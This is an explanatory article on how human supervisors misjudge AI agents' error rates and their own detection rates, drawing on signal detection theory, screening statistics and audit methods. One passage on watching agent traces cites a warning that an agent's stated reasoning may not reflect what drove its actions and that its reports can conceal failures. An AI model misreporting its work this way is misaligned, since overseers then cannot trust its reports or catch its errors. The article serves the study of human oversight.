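# Perceived and Actual Error Rates in Human Supervision of AI Assistants

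## What it means to misjudge an AI assistant's error rate

People who use AI systems for serious work usually have to check the results. As they do, they form estimates of how often the system makes mistakes and, though they seldom say so, of how well they notice those mistakes. Either estimate can be far too high or far too low. People rely largely on these two estimates to decide how closely to check a system and how much work to give it, so researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science have tried to compare both with measured rates.

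Suppose a software developer spends a day with a coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes, edits and runs code with little help. The agent submits sixty changes. The developer looks at each one, finds mistakes in two, sends those back and approves the rest. A week later a colleague audits all sixty, with more time and better tests, and finds mistakes in nine, including the two the developer caught. That day the developer would have estimated the agent's error rate at about 3 per cent, but by the colleague's standard it was 15 per cent.

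A supervisor is anyone who watches, reviews or approves what an automated system does, so the developer is the supervisor here. The actual error rate is the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong by an agreed standard, which the auditor found to be 15 per cent. The perceived error rate is the share the supervisor believes to be wrong, which for the developer is 3 per cent. Perceived reliability is the share the supervisor believes to be right, here 97 per cent.

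The phrase "by an agreed standard" matters in that definition because auditors miss mistakes too, and reasonable people disagree about whether clumsy but working code counts as one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists users' subjective and changing ideas of correctness among the difficulties of checking an agent. An accurate average can also mislead. If thirty of the sixty changes were small edits with one mistake, and the other thirty touched a database and had eight, then 15 per cent is a poor guide to either kind of work.

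### Four outcomes of a check

Each piece of work is either wrong or correct, and the supervisor either flags it or lets it pass. That gives four possible outcomes, with the developer's day filled in:

| | Supervisor flags it | Supervisor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Work is wrong | Detection (2) | Miss (7) |
| Work is correct | False alarm (0) | Correct acceptance (51) |

The detection rate is the share of actual errors that the supervisor flags, in this case two out of nine, or 22 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that the supervisor flags as wrong, here none out of 51. A supervisor can do well on one rate and badly on the other. Someone who flags everything, for example, is no use as a reviewer because they catch every error but also flag all the correct work.

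The developer sees the columns of this table but not the rows. By the end of the day, the developer has flagged two changes and approved 58. Among the approved changes, a miss looks the same as a correct acceptance until something breaks. A silent defect, such as wrong code that passes the available tests, can stay in a product for months. False alarms are more likely to be discovered, because a flag makes somebody look again.

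This way of sorting judgments comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about decisions based on noisy evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. They separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from sound work, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. They add that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect unfair outputs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break the task down further. The supervisor needs access to the relevant cue, and then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The developer's seven misses may therefore have different causes. One faulty change might have depended on a file that was never on the screen, another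 might have been in plain view but gone unnoticed late in the workday, and a third might have looked odd to the developer, who then decided it was probably intentional.

### Two beliefs and two gaps

Besides misjudging the agent, a developer can misjudge how many of its mistakes they would catch. A developer who expects to catch nine out of ten believes their detection rate is 90 per cent, but the measured rate is 22 per cent.

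These gaps can occur separately. One developer knows that her reviews are hasty and correctly estimates that she catches two or three mistakes in ten. She may still put the agent's error rate at 3 per cent, because she counts only the two mistakes she caught and never makes the simple adjustment for those she must have missed. A second developer has read an audit of the same agent on similar work and correctly expects about 15 per cent of its changes to be wrong, but he assumes that he catches nearly all of them. On a day with nine mistakes in 60 changes, he flags two and, since he keeps no tally, does not notice that this is far below the 15 per cent he expects. He regards the 58 changes he approved as practically clean, although seven of them are faulty.

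An audit report on the agent would correct the first developer's belief. The second developer has already read the report and needs evidence about his own reviewing. A third developer, who knows both figures but approves the work anyway because the deadline is tomorrow, is supervising poorly without misjudging either figure.

Supervisors can also be too pessimistic about how often the agent makes errors and how many of those errors they catch. A supervisor who keeps flagging correct work as wrong will overestimate the agent's error rate, and a modest one may catch most errors but believe they miss half.

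Writers on the subject often don't separate users' beliefs about the system from their beliefs about their own ability to check it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and they list the user's "trust and confidence in themselves and the system" as a single item among its causes. That is reasonable enough in a general account of accidents, but someone who approves a wrong output may have overrated either the system or their own check of it, and the approval alone does not show which. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) gives the misjudgment of oneself its own name and describes it as a divergence between confidence in verifying and competence at it.

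Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) draw a similar distinction in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, between the perceived reliability of an automated aid and the perceived reliability of doing the task by hand. They expect both perceptions to be biased, the first by a prior belief that machines perform almost perfectly and the second by people's tendency to overrate themselves. The second perception differs slightly from the one at issue here, which is a person's confidence that they would spot a fault in code somebody else has written, rather than that they could write the code themselves. A person may well be good at writing code without being very good at spotting such faults.

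### Trust, reliance and estimates

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, gives good reason not to treat the answers as estimates of the system's error rate. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. They place trust in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. An estimated error rate is a belief, trust is an attitude based on that belief and others, and reliance is the resulting behaviour.

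A person's estimate of an assistant's error rate does not fully determine how much they trust it or rely on it. A developer who expects 3 per cent of an agent's changes to be wrong might trust it to tidy up documentation but not to work with customer records, because the stakes are different. Reliance can also differ from trust. As Lee and See point out, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. A tired reviewer may also approve work that he does not much trust.

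An estimated error rate of 3 per cent can be checked against the true rate, which is not possible for a rating of five on a seven-point trust scale. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches a system's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them and distrust when it falls short, and they draw the match as a diagonal line on a graph. The graph is useful, but it requires trust and capability to share a common scale, which a questionnaire does not supply. For error rates, calibration has a narrower meaning, which is agreement between the reliability a person states and the measured rate.

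Dzindolet and colleagues describe a model by Marvin Cohen and others that defines trust as the perceived probability that the system will be reliable in a given situation. They contrast it with Bonnie Muir's theory, in which trust and perceived reliability are related but distinct. Trust ratings would serve as error estimates if the first model also described how people fill in questionnaires, but that seems doubtful. A trust rating is better treated as indirect evidence of a person's error estimate.

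The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley supplied the standard terms in 1997, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would give better results, and disuse as ignoring it when relying on it would. They also propose that people decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. If so, an operator who judges the machine's reliability correctly can still misuse it by underrating himself, or disuse it by overrating himself.

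### From autopilots to agents

The question arose in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the early evidence came from accidents. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet bound for Cali, Colombia, wrongly picked the first radio beacon that the flight computer listed, and the aircraft turned towards Bogotá and hit a mountain. Other operators relied on automation too little. Some paper-mill workers rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, and Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occurred because designers had ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. Military personnel showed both tendencies. Dzindolet and colleagues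 mention Gulf War soldiers who turned their automated systems off, while Kahn and colleagues find a tendency to favour the machine in the US Army's Patriot missile system and the human operator in the Navy's AEGIS.

These worries returned with language-model agents, whose error rates are harder to measure than an alarm's. An alarm has one job, and its maker can test how often it fails. An agent takes on whatever its user asks, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that nobody can list all its possible sequences of actions and failures in advance. A published error rate therefore seldom fits the work at hand, and supervisors have to rely more on their own estimates. The supervisor is usually also the user, with a job to finish and perhaps no training in oversight. The paper also cites what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an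 irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practised its operator is when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act nonetheless requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems as a safeguard against risks that remain after technical measures.

### What the supervisor of an agent does

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when other software acts on its output. The term "agent" has no agreed definition, but a workable one, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. The model outputs a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.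 People supervise this process in three main ways, and "error" means something different in each.

The first is approving single actions. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. An error here is an action that should not run, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder. Reading the code afterwards is no substitute for approving each action, because running a command or reading a password may leave no trace in the code change (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

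Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a second model, a classifier, now checks the agent's actions by default in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user returns to approving actions by hand. Someone who works this way now has to judge two systems, the agent and the classifier, and sees little of what passes between them.

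A supervisor watching a run follows the trace, the record of the agent's reasoning and steps, and interrupts when something looks wrong. It is not obvious what to count as an error in this case. If the agent takes a wrong turn and corrects it ten steps later, the supervisor sees an error that someone reading only the final result would miss. The trace can also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures.

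The last task is reviewing finished work, as in the developer's story. Claude Code also has a mode for this, in which it edits files without asking and the user reads the changes later. Here, an error is a defect in the product. The reviewer can take as long as the schedule allows, but has to judge the result without having watched the work being done.

In practice people mix these tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes overseeing coding agents as a shifting set of practices that begins when the developer configures the agent and plans the work. Skill at one task may not carry over to another, and the agent's error rate may also differ between tasks. A developer who approves two hundred commands, watches four runs and reviews sixty changes in one day could misjudge both the agent's error rate and their own detection rate for each of the three tasks.

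## How missed errors and false alarms distort the count

The developer who estimated the coding agent's error rate at 3 per cent divided two flags by sixty changes. Most supervisors have no better basis for an estimate. But the number of flags depends on how often the agent errs, how many of those errors the supervisor misses, and how much correct work the supervisor flags. A supervisor cannot separate these factors using the total alone.

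### From the actual rate to the perceived rate

Let p be the actual error rate, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. A share p of the work is wrong, and the supervisor flags a fraction H of it. The remaining share, 1 − p, is correct, and the supervisor flags a fraction F of that. If the supervisor takes every flag at face value, the perceived error rate q is the sum of the two:

q = pH + (1 − p)F

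Suppose a supervisor catches half of all errors (H = 0.5) and wrongly flags one correct output in twenty (F = 0.05). If an agent gets 2 per cent of its work wrong, 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors, of which the supervisor catches 10, and 980 correct outputs, of which the supervisor flags 49. The 59 flags suggest an error rate of 5.9 per cent, nearly three times the actual rate. If a second agent gets 20 per cent of its work wrong, the supervisor flags 100 of the 200 errors and 40 of the 800 correct outputs, which suggests an error rate of only 14 per cent. The supervisor reviews both agents in the same way but overestimates the first agent's error rate and underestimates the second's. The second agent errs ten times as often as the first, but its apparent error rate is less than two and a half times as high.

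Subtracting p from both sides of the formula shows where the overcount turns into an undercount:

q − p = F − p(1 − H + F)

The difference is zero when p equals F/(1 − H + F), a crossover usually written p*. For this supervisor it is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. Below p* the supervisor counts too many errors, and above it too few. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same crossover for AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Their example judge passes 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, so its crossover is an error rate of 25 per cent. The judge makes models with error rates above 25 per cent look better than they are and models below it look worse.

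A poor reviewer can still report the right number of errors, because misses and false alarms cancel out in the count when they are equal in number. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a case close to this. An AI judge checked whether items recommended by language models were in the catalogue. It made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, yet the overall rate it reported was off by only four percentage points. The paper notes that this cancelling keeps the reported rate close to the true one but doesn't make the verdict on any single item more reliable.

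### When the supervisor checks every alarm

If the supervisor instead investigates every alarm and withdraws the false ones, the second term of the formula disappears and q = pH. The count is then too low unless the supervisor misses no errors. The supervisor with H = 0.5 now counts 1 per cent for the better agent and 10 per cent for the worse one.

Checking the alarms made the count more accurate for the better agent, from 3.9 points too high to one point too low. It made the count less accurate for the worse agent, because the false alarms had offset some of the missed errors. For this supervisor, checking alarms improves the estimate only if the actual error rate is below about 5 per cent. Checking is still useful because it keeps people from redoing work that was fine. But a supervisor whose flags are all justified may take this as proof of careful reviewing, even though it doesn't show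 how many errors went unflagged.

Checking flags also takes effort. The share of flags that are real is pH/q, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives under its medical name, the positive predictive value. With the worse agent, 100 of the 140 flags are real. With the better one, only 10 of 59 are, so the supervisor finds nothing wrong in about five checks out of six. The supervisor might well start to dismiss flags after a glance, and each real error dismissed this way lowers H.

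### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a supervisor watches an agent take 100 actions, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The supervisor detects 14 per cent of errors and raises no false alarms. The chance that any one action is both wrong and noticed is 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7 per cent. The chance of noticing no errors in 100 actions is therefore 0.993¹⁰⁰, so just under half of such supervisors would notice none, even though the agent makes an average of five errors per session. If supervisors caught every error, fewer than one in a hundred would notice none.

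By the usual 5 per cent standard, the supervisor with the clean record can rule out only error rates above 21 per cent, because an agent with that rate would still give this supervisor a clean session about one time in twenty. A supervisor who catches every error could rule out any rate above 3 per cent. The clean record is also of little use for comparing agents. An agent that errs in 1 per cent of its actions would produce a clean session 87 per cent of the time, and one that errs in 5 per cent would do so 50 per cent of the time, so a clean session favours the better agent by less than two to one. With perfect detection, the ratio would be about sixty to one.

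These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster, as when one wrong assumption spoils a whole run, clean records will tend to be even more common.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a working system in which an AI judge served as a quality gate for agents that handle customers' transactions over several turns of conversation. The judge reported no defects in one batch, but human reviewers then confirmed 23. Its measured detection rate was about 20 per cent.

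### Working back to the actual rate

Anyone who has measured H and F on work with known faults can run the calculation in reverse. Solving the first formula for p gives

p = (q − F)/(H − F)

For the supervisor who counted 14 per cent, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.5 − 0.05), or 20 per cent, which is the actual rate. It comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and supplied the adjustment. Researchers who use AI judges have since adopted it, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for a model's failure rate, provided H is greater than F.

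The correction can be large and still leave much uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to rapid HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Twelve of 225 women tested positive, or 5.3 per cent. The corrected estimate is 2.4 per cent, with a larger standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, F, which was estimated from a separate study with only 32 uninfected participants, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, F would have been zero and the corrected estimate would have been 5.7 per cent.

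The estimate becomes less reliable as H approaches F, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If a reviewer flags 10 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of correct ones, and the agent's actual error rate is 10 per cent, the reviewer will flag 11 outputs in 200 on average. Two more flags, which could easily happen by chance, would raise the estimated error rate to 30 per cent, and two fewer would lower it to minus 10 per cent. If H and F are equal, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. As Edwards and colleagues explain, a test that is equally likely to be positive for sick and healthy people gives the same share of positives however common the disease is.

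*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same instability in AI judges, where the range of uncertainty can widen sharply when the two rates are close. Even for a fairly good judge, with H = 0.7 and F = 0.1, Lee and colleagues found in one worked case that an interval narrower than ten percentage points required people to grade about 200 answers, however many the judge graded on its own.

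When the observed rate q is lower than F, the corrected rate is negative. This happened in three of four cells for one dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where one of the judge's two rates was based on only three labelled cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but that zero is not evidence that errors are absent. For the gate that reported no defects, q = 0, so the formula cannot give a result above zero, even though people found 23 defects. An impossible value is better read as a warning that H and F do not fit the work at hand, or that the sample is too small.

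### Sensitivity and criterion

When a reviewer changes either H or F, the other usually changes too. Signal detection theory explains this link. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) set out the theory for airport screeners in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, and it also applies to other kinds of inspection.

Each output can be thought of as arousing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, measured on a single scale. Wrong outputs mostly arouse more suspicion than correct ones, but both vary, so some correct code looks odd and some faulty code looks normal. Plotted along the scale, the two kinds of output form overlapping humps. The reviewer picks a point on the scale, the criterion, and flags everything above it. H is the share of wrong outputs above the criterion, and F is the share of correct outputs above it. Lowering the criterion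 raises both rates. As long as the humps overlap, no criterion catches every error without some false alarms.

The usual version of the theory assumes that both humps are normal curves, the familiar bell shape, with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. It follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

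Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The position of the criterion is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

which measures how far it lies from the midpoint between the two peaks. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative one that the reviewer flags readily. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer is guessing. The supervisor with H = 0.5 and F = 0.05 has a d′ of 1.64 and a c of 0.82.

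Suppose this supervisor, Ana, has a colleague, Ben, who is equally good at telling wrong work from right but flags more readily. Ben detects 79 per cent of errors, but his false-alarm rate is 20 per cent.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 79% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Crossover p* | 9% | 49% |
| Perceived rate if 2% of work is wrong | 5.9% | 21% |
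| Perceived rate if 20% of work is wrong | 14% | 32% |

If Ana and Ben both review the agent that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and neither checks whether their flags are correct, Ana will believe that it errs in 14 per cent of cases and Ben will believe 32 per cent. They could argue about the agent without realising that they differ only in how suspicious they must be before they flag something.

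Their detection and false-alarm rates come from a simulated organisation in Gan and Gan (2026), *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, which models how well people check work when an automated checker fails. The simulation also includes a less skilled group, who detect 21.5 per cent of errors when their false-alarm rate is 5 per cent and 50.6 per cent when it is 20 per cent. At the higher false-alarm rate, they catch as many errors as Ana does, but their false-alarm rate is four times hers. A detection rate is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's skill without the false-alarm rate.

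Which criterion is best depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. It pays to flag an output only if the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from wrong work than from correct work. The required ratio, β*, is

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

and the best criterion is c* = ln β*/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the version with equal costs. When half the work is wrong and the costs are equal, β* is 1 and the best criterion is the midpoint. When 5 per cent is wrong, β* rises to 19, and for someone with Ana's sensitivity the best criterion is 1.79. She would then detect only one error in six. In 1,000 outputs she would miss about 42 of the 50 errors and raise about 4 false alarms, which makes 46 mistakes, against 50 if she had never looked at anything.

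When errors are rare, a reviewer who treats a needless second look and a faulty change that reaches customers as equally bad will catch few errors. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion moves back to the midpoint and the detection rate rises to 79 per cent. A low detection rate may therefore come from a careful reviewer who responds sensibly to the rarity of errors but underestimates the harm of missing one.

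People seem to adjust in roughly this way, though too little in the case researchers have studied most closely, in which an automated aid gives its verdict first. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reviews experiments of this kind, in which people shifted their criterion in the right direction after the aid's verdict, but less than the formula prescribes.

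### Why people miss rare errors more often

Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, suggest that H depends on p, although the formula for q treats H as a fixed property of the supervisor. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those at airport security. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. This became known as the low-prevalence effect. The researchers suggested that people give up sooner and sooner when they keep correctly answering "nothing there".

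Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern but disputed the cause. They asked twenty young adults to look for a tool among as many as 17 other objects, over 1,400 trials. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When targets appeared in 50, 10 and 2 per cent of displays, participants without the key missed 10, 19 and 31 per cent of them. Those with the key missed 4, 10 and 10 per cent, and the differences between these three rates were not statistically significant. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

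The false-alarm rates in the group without the key fell from 0.70 per cent to 0.06 per cent as targets became rarer. The formulas above give a d′ of about 3.7 for these group averages in both the most common and the rarest condition, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4, which is the pattern of a pure criterion shift. The value of c describes the pattern of answers but does not identify its cause, and Fleck and Mitroff attribute much of this shift to people responding too quickly rather than deciding to demand more evidence.

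Most later work found the same pattern. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the criterion changed with prevalence but sensitivity (d′) did not. They proposed that prevalence affects both how much evidence a person needs to call an item a target and how long the person searches before giving up. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect for psychology, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its size may be somewhat inflated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data.

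It is harder to tell whether sensitivity stays the same, because d′ may be the wrong measure. It assumes that the distributions for targets and non-targets have the same spread. Some prohibited items in baggage are much harder to see than others, which would make the target distribution wider. Sterchi and colleagues tested this by asking 31 professional screeners to report prohibited items more readily. The screeners' d′ fell, although only their willingness to flag had changed. An alternative measure that allows for unequal spreads, with a ratio of 0.6 between them, stayed constant. A second experiment with 124 screeners yielded a ratio of 0.5.

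The bias runs the other way when people become more reluctant to report a target. Take a screener with H = 0.5, F = 0.05 and a spread ratio of 0.6. If this screener raises the criterion until F is 1 per cent, H falls to 34 per cent and d′ rises from 1.64 to 1.92, although the screener is no better at detecting targets. This rise could mask a real loss of sensitivity at low prevalence by leaving d′ unchanged. There are some signs of such a loss. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (2015) found slightly lower sensitivity when targets were rarer, though the change was tiny compared with the change in the criterion. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, and changing the criterion cannot help them detect an object they never looked at. Collins and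 Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, cite earlier work in which people failed to recognise rare targets even while looking directly at them. A correction key would not help with those misses either. Software defects probably vary in difficulty at least as much as knives and guns do, so the same caution applies to any d′ for code review.

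The effect also appears outside the laboratory, though not in every study. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. But Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier radiological study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. They add that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas their own participants answered in under three seconds on average. A person who approves an agent's commands with a keystroke every few seconds is more like those participants than the radiologists, but this is less true of a person who reads a long code change.

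People are more likely to miss rare kinds of target, even when targets in general are not so rare. Players of a phone game called *Airport Scanner* spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The two groups contained different items, so difficulty or unfamiliarity may account for part of that gap. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) found that people looking for two targets during the same search missed the rarer one more often. This is a tighter comparison because general tiredness or haste would have affected both targets. A supervisor's overall detection rate for an agent's errors may therefore hide a much lower rate for the unusual kind.

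Better incentives help to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), a higher reward for rare targets improved detection, but how often a target appeared had a stronger influence than the reward.

It is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to someone supervising an agent, partly because supervisors seldom learn which of their approvals were mistakes. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without such feedback, the criterion moves the other way, and people begin to count borderline cases as members of the category that has become rare. A supervisor whose criterion moved this way would keep finding fault with an agent that had improved.

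If the criterion does rise as errors become rarer, the count can become more accurate while the review catches a smaller share of the errors. Suppose that Ana's detection rate of 50 per cent and false-alarm rate of 5 per cent come from a test in which a fifth of the outputs were wrong. She then supervises an agent that errs in 2 per cent of its work. Because she finds so few errors, she becomes more reluctant to flag, and her false-alarm rate falls to 1 per cent. With the same d′, her detection rate drops to 25 per cent. Her perceived error rate is now 1.5 per cent, which is much closer to the true 2 per cent than the 5.9 per cent she would have counted with her old criterion, but she misses three-quarters of the errors instead of half. An analyst who corrected her new count with the rates from the old test would get an error rate of minus 8 per cent.

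## How detection and false-alarm rates are measured

The analyst who corrected Ana's count needed her detection rate but could not have calculated it from her records alone. A log of flags and approvals shows how many errors she caught, but not how many there were in total.

The same gap appears in *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers checked all 316 mistakes that the program reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. This check could not measure how many mistakes the program had missed, so to estimate that, they inserted 90 mistakes of their own. The program found 60 per cent of them.

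Besides planting errors, an investigator can re-examine work the supervisor has approved, compare two reviewers, or wait for failures to come to light.

### Planted errors

The investigator mixes known errors into the supervisor's ordinary work without marking them. The detection rate is the number of these errors the supervisor flags divided by the number planted. In live work, someone also has to remove the planted errors before they do damage.

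Many airports routinely use threat image projection (TIP), in which the X-ray system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, a study of screener training, quotes a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

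European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP hit rate is too low, so it matters whether the rate reflects their ability to find real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the hit rates with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projections also found more of the real items. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a chance of about 85 per cent instead of 79 per cent.

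However, the screeners averaged 79 per cent in the covert tests and did better on projections. Buser and colleagues caution that someone who finds 90 per cent of projections will probably find fewer than 90 per cent of real threats. Some projections are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport, where the average hit rate was 88 per cent. The screeners judged that 34 per cent of the images contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for images of loose items in trays and 8 per cent for images of bags.

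Hit rates also rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the pictures. TIP is therefore better for ranking screeners than for estimating what share of real threats they would find.

TIP also changes the performance it measures. The system at this airport added a threat to about 2.9 per cent of bags, far more often than real threats occur, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The measured rate is therefore probably higher than the same screener would achieve without TIP. But constant testing can show when detection falls. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on screening research, describes a study in which TIP hit rates dropped by 2 per cent after ten minutes of heavy workload, then fell faster as the shift went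 on.

When errors are planted in an agent's work, the measured detection rate depends on which kinds are chosen. The program in *To Err Is Human* found 67 per cent of the planted mistakes in formulas but only 54 per cent of those in cross-references. Real errors from past work are a safer choice than invented ones. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), the mammography study, used real cancers, including some that an earlier reader had passed as clear. The cases were given fictitious names and records and added to a hospital's screening work over nine months, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 per cent to 1 per cent. The specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers at work, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case.

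### Audits of approved work

Planting errors cannot reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to plant, so an audit examines errors that actually occurred. The auditor takes a random sample of the work, including work the supervisor approved, and reviews it without seeing the supervisor's verdicts.

Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 outputs and flags 60. An auditor examines all 60 and finds that 40 are real errors. The auditor then examines 200 of the 940 approved outputs, chosen at random, and finds 10 errors. This is an error rate of 5 per cent, which suggests that about 47 of the 940 approved outputs are wrong. The supervisor therefore caught 40 of roughly 87 errors, a detection rate of about 46 per cent.

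The auditor needs to work blind because signs of trouble are easier to see in hindsight. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of breast cancers missed at screening range from 10 to 35 per cent, depending on whether the person re-reading the old mammogram knew that cancer was later found. An auditor who knows that a colleague approved the work may be more likely to approve it too.

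Auditors also miss errors, which inflates the supervisor's measured detection rate. If the auditor in this example caught only half of the errors in the approved sample, the supervisor missed about 94 errors rather than 47, and the true detection rate was 30 per cent. This bias is likely because the errors that got past the supervisor are probably harder than average to spot.

### Two reviewers and capture–recapture

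Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain the version for two people who inspect the same work separately. Here is an example with invented numbers:

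| | Reviewer B found it | Reviewer B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A found it | 12 | 12 |
| Reviewer A missed it | 8 | unknown |

A found 24 errors and B found 20, of which 12 were the same. A therefore found 12 of B's 20 errors, or 60 per cent. If the two worked independently and all errors are equally easy to find, A should also have found about 60 per cent of all the errors. That puts the total at 24/0.6, or 40. Together the reviewers found 32 different errors, so about 8 remain. In general, if A finds a errors, B finds b, and m are the same, the estimated total is

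N = ab/m

which is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Chapman's correction for small counts, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 39.4 here. The estimate also supplies both detection rates, 60 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B.

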